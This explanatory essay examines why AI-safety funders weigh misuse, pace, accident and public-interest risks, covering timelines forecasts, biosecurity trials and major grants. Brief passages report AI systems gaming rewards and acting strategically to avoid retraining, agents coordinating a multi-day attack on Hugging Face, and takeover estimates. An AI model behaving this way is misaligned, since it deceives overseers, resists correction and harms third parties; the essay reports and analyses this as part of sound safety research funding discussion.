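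By 2025 engineered pathogens had become the leading concern about misuse. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, warned that AI could help people create pathogens far more lethal and transmissible than any in nature. They also feared that authoritarian governments would use advanced surveillance and personalised propaganda to entrench their power. They had more evidence to cite than Karnofsky did. AI systems had improved quickly at virology, and in February 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had said that their models were approaching the ability to help someone design a biological weapon. Companies cannot fully predict a model's abilities before they build it, so thousands of people might be using a dangerous ability before anyone noticed it.

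AI could help bioterrorists and repressive governments in different ways. A would-be bioterrorist usually lacks knowledge and skill, so the danger depends on how far AI can make up for them. A secret police force has both but lacks enough loyal staff to read everybody's messages, and AI could read them instead. An experiment that found chatbots to be poor laboratory tutors would therefore weaken the fear of bioterrorism but not the fear of entrenched dictatorship. Permanent harm is also easier to explain in the political case, because epidemics usually end, while a dictatorship that could identify every opponent early might block the ordinary ways dictatorships fall.

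### Why speed counts as a risk

The "pace" of AI progress can mean how soon transformative AI will arrive, which an AI timeline estimates. It can also mean takeoff speed, which is how quickly the world goes from AI that is very useful to AI that can do nearly all mental work. The two can vary independently, so transformative AI might arrive late but abruptly. An early arrival leaves less time for research and legislation, while an abrupt takeoff leaves less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

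People usually make a technology safe by trial and error. After something goes wrong, engineers find the fault and legislators write a rule. The 2015 investigation expressed doubt that this would work for highly capable AI. Engineers can be confident that a bridge is safe because they understand its materials well and it has only one purpose. An AI system that learns quickly and works in many settings may have changed before anyone understands its last mistake.

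Karnofsky also worried that a few breakthroughs with very general uses could improve many abilities at once, leaving society little chance to anticipate or adapt to them. Competition would make this worse. A company that spends three more months on testing may lose its customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to cut the tests short even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Berger and Oehlsen extended the worry to governments, suggesting that military and information systems could change so fast that states misread one another in a crisis and escalate by accident.

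Slower progress is not necessarily better. Berger and Oehlsen quote Luke Muehlhauser, who admitted in 2020 that he could not tell whether speeding up AI in general would help or harm. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, which would be a good setting for introducing a dangerous technology. But it would also leave less time to develop and test safeguards.

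The two worries can conflict. Berger and Oehlsen think it very important that democracies keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, so fear of misuse by dictators is a reason for democracies to keep moving fast, even though fear of a race is a reason to slow down. A funder who shares both worries has to hope for safeguards that slow the leader only a little, which may be part of the appeal of technical research and testing.

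### At least 10 per cent by 2036

Open Philanthropy's urgency in 2016 rested on an estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) counted AI as transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that remade the world, or most of the world's full-time jobs at roughly the cost of a human worker. AI would also qualify if a technology built around it, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, brought about change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The definition is deliberately loose. A system could meet it without resembling a human mind, and having several ways to qualify makes it more likely that someone will develop transformative AI.

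He looked first at surveys of experts. The one he thought most useful had asked leading researchers when there would be a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2024 and their mean answer was 2034, both within his 20-year period. But he suspected that most had answered without much thought, that enthusiasts were more likely to reply, and that few had allowed for how quickly money and people were then entering the field. He thought these faults were serious and biased the answers in both directions.

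He gave much more weight to long discussions with Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three junior researchers who were also close friends. With three other early-career researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that people could manage and machines could not. The question was whether each item would need its own invention or a few general methods would deal with most of them. Recent progress favoured general methods. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, had cut the error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, below the 5.1 per cent of a trained human. Similar methods had worked for speech and the board game Go. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of experiment. Together, the six researchers' opinions pointed to a chance of 10 per cent or more.

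Karnofsky acknowledged that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the probability, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the over-optimistic forecasts of an earlier generation of AI researchers. But he said he had investigated the question and could have reached a lower estimate. He would have given 5 per cent or less, for example, to the idea that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky replied that Ng might be right that some kinds of AI were centuries away, but that he could find no systematic argument for this and many experts disagreed.

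The estimate of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 was the considered opinion of a small, friendly group, which makes it more reliable than a guess but far less reliable than a measurement. It is also almost impossible to refute, because it implies a 90 per cent chance that transformative AI will not arrive by then.

### Later forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff

Over the following years, Open Philanthropy's researchers tried to give the estimate a stronger basis. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* collects the results, with the caveat that they do not represent an institutional view, because staff often disagreed.

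The best known is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when someone could afford it. No one knew the amount, so she averaged several guesses based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one from the total computation in all animal brains over evolution. Her central estimate for transformative AI was about 2050, with a 15 per cent chance by 2036.

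Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her central estimate for transformative AI forward to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 to 35 per cent. Her most important reason was that automating AI research might be enough, whereas she had previously imagined that a transformative system would need to do nearly all the work of a remote employee, including science. If people would need ten years to train an AI scientist, automated researchers who made the work go ten times faster would cut that to one. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

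Takeoff speed was the subject of Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of mental work, weighted by its economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. His basic quantity is "effective compute":

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

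Davidson's best guess was that the final stage needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, or four successive tenfold increases. If human effort alone delivered half of one such increase a year, this would take eight years. But AI that can do a fifth of mental work can also help to improve software and chips, which speeds up growth. With his best guess for each input, this cut the time to about five years. When he let the uncertain inputs vary, the median fell to about three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than ten months and a 10 per cent chance of more than twelve years. The model's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that could do essentially all mental tasks as well as a professional, was 2043.

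| Forecast | Year made | Chance by 2036 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2016 | At least 10% | – |
| Cotra's report | 2020 | 15% | About 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | 35% | About 2040 |
| Davidson (AGI) | 2023 | – | 2043 |

Even these dates now look late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one number. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the real improvement was about 200 per cent. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and had based it mainly on a single paper about image recognition. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her and Davidson to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would take about seven years to cross at a constant 3.6-fold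 a year, but less than four at 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the corrected numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

Cotra's forecast gives some reason to trust her method, but its imprecision is alarming. She was right that progress would follow computing power, which many of her critics doubted, but she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

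In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 at about 5 per cent, a figure he described as highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. He argues in part that competition will give people strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, and that a flawed one may look attractive enough to use anyway.

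In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the 10 per cent estimate had once felt very bold but now seemed accurate or even conservative. Coefficient Giving took a more urgent tone in its 2026 account of why it was giving more and deciding faster, reporting that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive "within the next few years". The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking had also come to expect it sooner, because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, the leading companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI every day. The revenue is probably the best of this evidence, since customers who pay year after year are hard to fool, although it shows only that AI is useful, not that it is about to transform the world. The account's author was uncertain about the dates and thought most of the organisation's work worth doing even if transformative AI arrived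 much later.

In *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026), Coefficient Giving's deputy director for global catastrophic risks, told his family why the technology worried him. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, a forum post introducing the letter, he wrote that he had worked on AI risk for a couple of years but had only recently come to feel "more viscerally" that transformative change might be very near. He asked readers not to treat his claims as independent evidence. This was wise because many people at such an organisation read the same forecasts and talk to one another.

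### Other funders' reasons

Humanity AI and the older foundations behind it object to the pace of AI because companies put the technology into schools, workplaces and public services before the people affected have had any say. This objection does not depend on a forecast. A slower takeoff in Davidson's sense would not satisfy them if the same few companies still made all the decisions.

The OpenAI Foundation prefers the word "resilience", which suggests that powerful AI is coming and that society should learn to withstand it. This approach can do a lot of good. A vaccine factory, for example, is useful regardless of who made the virus. But the approach does not address the speed of AI development, and this suits the foundation's financial interests because its wealth consists almost entirely of rights in OpenAI.

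Some donors would rather slow the technology down. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did so. A pause would address the concern about pace directly, because it would provide extra time, which no other measure does. The usual objection is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would catch up.

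AI forecasts also depend on whether governments could enforce a pause, which is an open question. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that her dates assumed nobody would intervene. Advanced chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, and governments already restrict nuclear power and human cloning. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that left it out would be badly wrong. Another reader replied that people would not demand serious rules until AI had arrived, and that governments would want it for themselves.

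### Has AI made misuse easier?

The evidence on whether AI raises biological risks was contradictory from the start. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers covered in the same 2024 news article. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research institute RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Most such studies tested what people could find out or plan, but making a virus also takes practical laboratory skill.

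Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials to use.

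Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, though chance could plausibly explain the gap. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the chat records, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, which helps to explain why the effect was not larger. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

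The trial is the best evidence that sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism have. It suggests that a lack of laboratory skill is a real obstacle, and it probably understates the obstacles a terrorist would face, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a terrorist would have to build or infiltrate one. But it does not show that AI makes no difference, because only nine people finished and the main comparison could have missed anything short of a very large effect. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026, and better models may correct errors in genetic sequences. The trial also did not cover trained biologists who lack one particular skill, and they may be more dangerous than complete beginners.

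The case for concern is stronger in computing than in biology, because attackers don't need hands-on laboratory skills. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI's own agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident is evidence of what AI systems can do, but it doesn't show that criminals have used them this way. Abilities that the leading AI developers' models have today tend to reach cheaper and more widely available models later, which is how a terrorist group would most plausibly get them.

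### Is AI moving as fast as the forecasts say?

The most widely cited measure of pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that a model succeeds at on half of its attempts. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten wrote that models were working through tasks that take people hours and would soon reach tasks that take a full day. METR reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure.

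METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated estimates for 2026, put the current rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in less than four months. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because laboratories had been quickly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, and that share could not keep rising for long. Even so, it said the current rate suggested that AGI was only about three years away.

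AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected. Cotra, who has since moved to METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written within a couple of months, reports that her predictions for software engineering already looked much too conservative. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers.

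Even people who expect fast progress mostly doubt the earliest dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. In January, Planned Obsolescence put the chance of nearly complete automation of AI research during 2026 at 10 per cent, and the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 0.5 per cent.

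Sceptics of short timelines can accept METR's numbers but reject the conclusions people draw from them. The tasks are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a model that fails half the time can't replace an employee. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises inferring from such results that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with ties to effective altruism, cites soaring revenue but also AI's continuing trouble with running a business.

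Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on the thermometer, but no scale of AI ability has equal steps. Going from one hour to two on METR's chart may be a larger or smaller advance than going from ten to twenty. A steeply rising curve might therefore reflect steady or even slowing progress in what people care about. Lewis's point is correct, and it rules out confident claims that AI in general is improving "exponentially" or that its progress has stalled. It matters less for particular tasks. If AI agents can keep up an attack on a website for several days, its defenders need to know that whether or not the underlying curve is exponential.

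Social pressure is another reason to doubt these forecasts. The people who produce them know each other, and their work seems more important if the forecasts are right. Cotra acknowledged in 2022 that most of her friends already believed in short timelines, that she constantly heard hers were too long, and that she was less curious than she should have been about criticism from economists and others who thought them too short. She also described a pressure in the other direction, since a large revision would make her earlier judgement look bad. So far, this group has erred more through caution than through alarm. That record deserves some weight, although a few years of errors in one direction cannot show that the next error will be in the same direction.

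Astral Codex Ten objects to the common conclusion that, because of this uncertainty, nothing unusual will happen. A forecast can be wrong in either direction, as Cotra's was. This answers people who find doubt reassuring, but it gives less support to a funder who wants to stake hundreds of millions of dollars on the next three years in particular, because that choice needs evidence for early dates, not just a lack of evidence against them. Karnofsky's original case needed less evidence, because he argued only that a 10 per cent chance over 20 years was enough to justify making a start.

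## Why do some funders treat AI risk as a technical problem?

Some funders put research first because they think accident risk, the risk that an AI system does great harm that nobody intended, is harder to reduce through law than misuse or reckless haste. Misuse and haste come from the way people behave, and governments have long used laws against both. A government can also order engineers to build a safe system, but the order achieves little if the engineers do not know how. These funders also argue that AI companies have too little reason to pay for the research, although they could easily do so.

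### Pursuing the wrong goal well

Developers can rarely write down everything they want from an AI system, so they give it something measurable to maximise, such as the score in a video game. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that more capable systems would pursue such goals more effectively and in ways that are harder to foresee. In his example, a system tampers with its own reward sensor, and in doing so it carries out the task it was given, which was to maximise the sensor's reading. Making the system more intelligent would not fix this, because its intelligence is what allows it to tamper with the sensor. Researchers would have to design a system that pursues a result in the world, which it can observe only indirectly, and treats the sensor's reading as evidence of that result rather than as the goal.

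Karnofsky also worried that a system might not notice when its circumstances had changed. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI, illustrated this fragility with a picture of a panda crafted so that an image-recognition network would get it wrong, although no human would. He called it a simple example and not a full picture of the problem. A powerful system might fail in the same way in situations that its training had not covered, and its supervisors might not realise in time. Similarly, a weaker Go player cannot tell whether a program's strange move is a blunder or brilliant.

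Better laws would not solve this on their own. If a government banned the release of any system that would tamper with its reward, but nobody knew how to remove that tendency or test for it, companies trying to comply could not be sure they had succeeded, and inspectors could not be sure of catching violations. A ban on building this kind of AI system at all would avoid the problem because it requires much less understanding of how the systems work. The accident argument therefore supports research mainly if someone is going to build them.

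Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely. He expected people to take precautions, and the researchers he talked to disagreed widely about the size of the danger. His case rested on how much harm such an accident could do. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen noted that AI systems had exploited flaws in their rewards and acted strategically to avoid retraining, even in fairly simple training environments. These are small versions of the failure Karnofsky described. They show that he was right about the mechanism, but they are weaker evidence that such a failure would get past the precautions around a system that could do serious damage.

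Dewey distinguished this danger, which he called misalignment, from strategic risks. Misalignment means that people cannot make influential AI systems reliably pursue the objectives their operators intend, and alignment is the work of preventing it. Strategic risks come from how governments and companies respond to the prospect of transformative AI. They might race one another, attack a rival before it gets ahead, or use the technology for their own benefit at everyone else's expense. Solving misalignment would not remove these risks, because a dictator could still use a perfectly obedient system for his own ends.

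The distinction matters to a funder because misalignment and strategic risks call for different people. Dewey thought university machine learning departments already had the right people to work on misalignment. Work on strategic risks needed people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and he could find no academic field that had them. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field".

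### Why companies spend too little

The economic argument is that safety research is a public good, because once someone publishes a result, everyone can use it, including rivals who paid nothing. Suppose a study would cost $10 million and prevent $100 million of harm, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the company best placed to do the study. The company would lose $5 million by doing it, while the world as a whole would gain $90 million. A donor who cares about everyone's losses therefore has a reason to pay. Competition makes the company even less willing, because the same researchers could be improving its products.

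Berger and Oehlsen give weak commercial incentives of this kind as a reason for concentrating on the worst risks from AI. Schmidt Sciences makes a more precise argument in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. It accepts that the leading companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, and argues only that they have less incentive to do basic research with no foreseeable product, especially if the benefits are distant or spread across many people.

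That narrower claim is more convincing. Companies have good commercial reasons to fix faults that their customers notice, such as an assistant that deletes the wrong files. They have much less reason to study faults that might appear only in systems several years away, or that would harm people who aren't their customers. A philanthropist who wants to add something should therefore look for research that companies have little commercial reason to fund.

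Philanthropy is only one possible remedy for a market failure. Governments usually pay for public goods, and a law that made AI companies liable for the harm they cause would give them a reason to do the research themselves. The economic argument therefore supports legislation as much as it supports grants. Michael Belinsky, who leads the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, in effect answered this point in the organisation's *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), where he described the field as underfunded by companies, governments and philanthropists.

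### The attractions for a cautious funder

Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good in this field. In 2016 he believed regulating AI would probably be useless or worse, because the systems of the day posed few risks and did a lot of good, and strict rules might drive research abroad or underground. If Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about misuse, they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, which could make bad rules more likely. A grant to a computer scientist carried much less political risk.

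Treating AI risk as a technical problem also helped the funder's reputation among researchers. Karnofsky feared that alarming news stories would turn AI researchers against the subject, and that they would take it less seriously if donors promoted research that leading scientists had not endorsed. A professor could work on a well-defined problem about rewards without accepting any forecast about transformative AI. A few weeks after publishing his case, Karnofsky added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper that set out several such problems. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who had advised him on his forecast, were among the paper's co-authors. A year later, Dewey reported that finding common ground with researchers had been easier than expected.

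Technical work also seemed likely to be useful in many futures. A solution might apply directly to transformative AI or be a step towards one that did. Karnofsky thought the work could also help with misuse, because attention could shift to misuse if researchers found that accidents were easy to prevent. If accidents proved hard to prevent, the work would be even more valuable.

This flexibility was reasonable when nobody knew what transformative AI would look like, but if an argument justifies a grant whatever the research finds, the funder has no point at which to stop funding.

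Dewey had two further reasons, both practical. The first was that a donor could pay for everything a new research field needs at once. It needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. The second was that Open Philanthropy could track how many people worked in the field and how good they were, whereas nobody can measure how a grant changes the course of history. Dewey acknowledged that growth might turn out to be the wrong aim, and a field can grow without getting closer to an answer.

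### From scattered grants to large laboratories

Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 set the pattern for treating AI risk as a technical problem. It funded most of a three-year programme of expert-reviewed grants, which introduced respected academics to a subject few of them had worked on. Open Philanthropy also formed some of its first relationships with leading researchers through the programme, because Dewey had worked on the call for proposals.

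Open Philanthropy then began to support institutes and universities directly. By the middle of 2017, according to Dewey, it had funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Its biggest academic grants went to Stuart Russell and several other professors at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. It had also entered an unusual partnership with OpenAI, then a non-profit. Other professors received small planning grants, which gave staff time to find out where the professors' interests overlapped with Open Philanthropy's. Dewey was also preparing a fellowship for doctoral students, because he expected them to do much of the best work. He thought students were a good investment even if transformative AI came early, since they already had most of the skills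 they needed.

Eight years later, the field was large enough for an open competition. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. These included attacking AI systems to expose their weaknesses, studying deception, finding ways to see what happens inside a model, and developing theories that predict its behaviour. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new organisation. Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at first, to attract newcomers. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well, which matters when one funder provides so much of the money.

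Open Philanthropy considered two situations. In one, AI systems roughly as capable as people would do most office work within a few years, and someone would have to keep them under control. In the other, these systems would help to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Safety methods that depend on people checking a system's work might then fail, because the system could outwit the people checking it. Preparing for this would take fundamental research, which often needs decades to produce anything practical, and a funder that expects human-level AI within a few years cannot count on having that long.

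The call was only part of the organisation's technical programme. Its technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

Schmidt Sciences has stayed closer to the original academic model. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models, or about $370,000 each. The recipients included Bengio; Zico Kolter, a professor who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Few other parts of the field bring together people who disagree so much about how dangerous AI is. This is an advantage of framing the problem as one of measurement, since both sides can use an accurate test. Schmidt Sciences thinks many existing tests are brittle and easy to train a model to pass.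 For its 2026 round, it invited proposals for one- to three-year projects of up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million for more ambitious work.

By 2025, some funders were financing whole laboratories. FAR AI, a research group that also receives money through the S-process, secured commitments of more than $30 million that year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's main supporters.

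Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that started in June 2026 and announced the grant the following month. The grant was sixteen times the size of Musk's gift and four times the budget of the 2025 call. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calls it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. Its other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group.

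Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant in which $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. Because time is short, Resolution wants to do rigorous research at closer to the speed of the AI companies, partly by having AI systems do some of the theoretical work. AI may be able to speed up fundamental research that might otherwise take decades, but researchers would then need to check the work of the same kind of system they are trying to make safe. Mathematical theory is a sensible place to try this, because a proof is easier to check than most other work. Resolution also says that it may instead find evidence of why alignment is hard, which would be worth knowing before anyone builds a superintelligence.

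A grant of more than $70 million over two years expands Redwood Research, an established laboratory. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives a figure of $36 million, close to one year's share of the amount Coefficient Giving reports. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

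Coefficient Giving has also put an initial $10 million into the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in July 2026. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. Its first full semester begins in January 2027. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems whose answers they do not know. As in Dewey's plan, though in a different academic department, the money pays for talented people to spend time on the subject in the hope that some will stay.

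### Does safety research speed up AI?

Research that makes an AI system follow instructions also makes it a better product. In 2017 Dewey was very hopeful about a method that the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind had just published together. In this method, people rate a system's behaviour and the ratings guide its learning. Open Philanthropy had not funded that research. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 helped start the race that safety funders now worry about.

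Berger and Oehlsen reply that safety is itself a form of progress, because it makes a technology more useful and more acceptable to the public and prevents disasters that could stop progress altogether. They therefore accept that safety work can speed up AI, and they count this as a benefit. That position is consistent with their belief that AI will most likely do more good than harm, but it fits less well with their fear that AI is moving too fast for society to prepare. If a safety method brings powerful AI closer, it has to reduce the risk by more than the lost time would have, and no funder has shown how to work that out.

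The grants are too small to speed up AI just by adding to total spending, which is some reassurance. Spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, and even the whole grant to Resolution is less than a thousandth of what the industry spends on them in a year. But a single good idea could speed up AI, and a hits-based funder can't easily dismiss that possibility because it bets on rare, large successes.

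A better answer to the objection is to choose the research carefully. Resolution has ruled out the large, costly training runs that companies use to create more powerful models. Several areas in the 2025 call, such as removing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, would add little to the model's commercial value. The objection is serious for new training methods but weak for tests and independent investigations.

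### Would companies do the work anyway?

Some researchers told Dewey that companies would have to fix misalignment to sell anything, because an AI system that does not do what its operators want is not much use to them. Others thought there were many problems that nobody knew how to approach, and most were somewhere in between. Dewey replied that if Open Philanthropy built up the field and the problems then turned out to be easy, "that seems pretty good". This makes sense as insurance, but he did not mention that the same money and gifted students could have gone to another cause, or to the strategic risks that companies will not solve in order to sell their products.

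The companies themselves say they want help. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, an outside research fund, and said that no single organisation could make AGI safe. Independent research is easy to endorse, and the gift is less than a twentieth of the grant to Resolution. If this gift is a fair guide to how much outside research companies will pay for, most of that research does depend on donors.

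Moving researchers from one employer to another adds less than the size of a grant suggests. Irving and several of his colleagues were already working on alignment for the British government, and Tsimerman had taken leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. The difference these grants make therefore depends on how much faster the same people can work with more money, and on whom they recruit. The 30 mathematicians are the clearest addition, since few of them would probably have come to the subject otherwise.

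Independence is the strongest reason to fund work that a company could also do. OpenAI can investigate an attack by its own agents, but outsiders have little reason to trust a favourable result. The same result is more credible from an investigator who does not work for the company. However, this independence is often incomplete. OpenAI provided access to its models for Schmidt Sciences' programme, and researchers who study the most capable systems generally need a company's permission to use them.

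### Whose goals should the system serve?

Dewey defined success as a system that does what its "operators" intend. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy worried about AI whose goals conflict with those of "its developers and users". But developers and users often want different things. A company may want its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, while a lonely user may be better off ending the conversation. A system can be perfectly aligned with the company and still be bad for the user. Both descriptions also leave out people who are neither developers nor users, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects.

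Funders who treat AI risk as a technical problem also acknowledge other concerns. Dewey counted the question of who benefits among the strategic risks, and said that transformative AI should be used "in a way that benefits the most people the most". Tsimerman says that he worries about the economy, bad actors and good actors with different values, but has chosen to work on the science. This division of labour has a sound basis, because a decision about whose goals a system should have, however fairly people reach it, cannot take effect until engineers can give the system a goal and be confident that it will pursue it.

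The division works only if both halves get done, and in roughly the right order. If the engineers succeed first, the companies and governments that own the systems will be able to direct them before anyone else has agreed on the terms. Dewey's account suggests that this order was the more likely one, because research on making AI obey had a head start over research on who should direct it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had already made large grants for research on misalignment, while its work on strategic risks was, in his words, "pretty scattered and experimental".

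## Why do others treat AI as a question of ethics and public interest?

In 2017, while Open Philanthropy was still unsure how to fund work on who should direct AI, another group of donors started with that question. Their concern did not depend on forecasts, because software was already helping to decide who got a loan, which news stories people saw and which defendants stayed in jail before trial. Most of the people affected could not find out how it worked.

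### The argument

The case for treating AI as a matter of public interest has four steps:

1. AI already affects people in courts, workplaces, schools and the news.
2. Building and using such systems involves choices about values as well as engineering.
3. A few companies make many of those choices, mostly out of public view.
4. The people who live with the results should have a say.

A hypothetical example shows why the second step is plausible. A court uses a program to score defendants and jails everyone above a certain score until trial. With a high cut-off, it jails 100 people, 40 of whom would have committed a crime if released. With a lower cut-off, it jails 200, of whom 60 would have. The lower cut-off prevents 20 more people from offending but also jails 80 more who would not have offended. A statistician can supply these numbers, and a better program would improve them, but engineering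 cannot settle whether the trade-off is fair.

The third step is only partly true. In this example a company wrote the program, but the court bought it and chose the cut-off, so a funder who wants to change the outcome may get further with a legislature or a city council than with the company.

Funders give two reasons for the fourth step, often together. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* argues that the communities most affected by AI deserve the greatest say in its future, and that they often see most clearly what a fairer future would need. The second reason, about knowledge, is sometimes wrong. A warehouse worker knows which targets cause injuries but may not know whether a program will still work when the stock changes. The first reason is about rights and does not depend on who knows best, just as people may vote without passing an exam. However, it does not help resolve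 disagreements among the people affected. Defendants and victims of crime both have a lot at stake in the court's cut-off, and they would probably set it differently.

Katy Knight, who runs the Siegel endowment, says that AI's future "isn't a technical problem to be solved by engineers" but a democratic challenge. Her claim goes too far, because somebody has to measure an AI program's errors before anyone can debate them. But it explains why public-interest funders look for different experts. Daniel Dewey wanted machine-learning professors and their students, whereas a public-interest funder may learn more from a public defender, a teacher or a union organiser.

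The two kinds of funder also define success differently. Funders of technical research want a system that reliably does what its operators intend, whereas a public-interest funder can count a city's decision not to buy the system as a success.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

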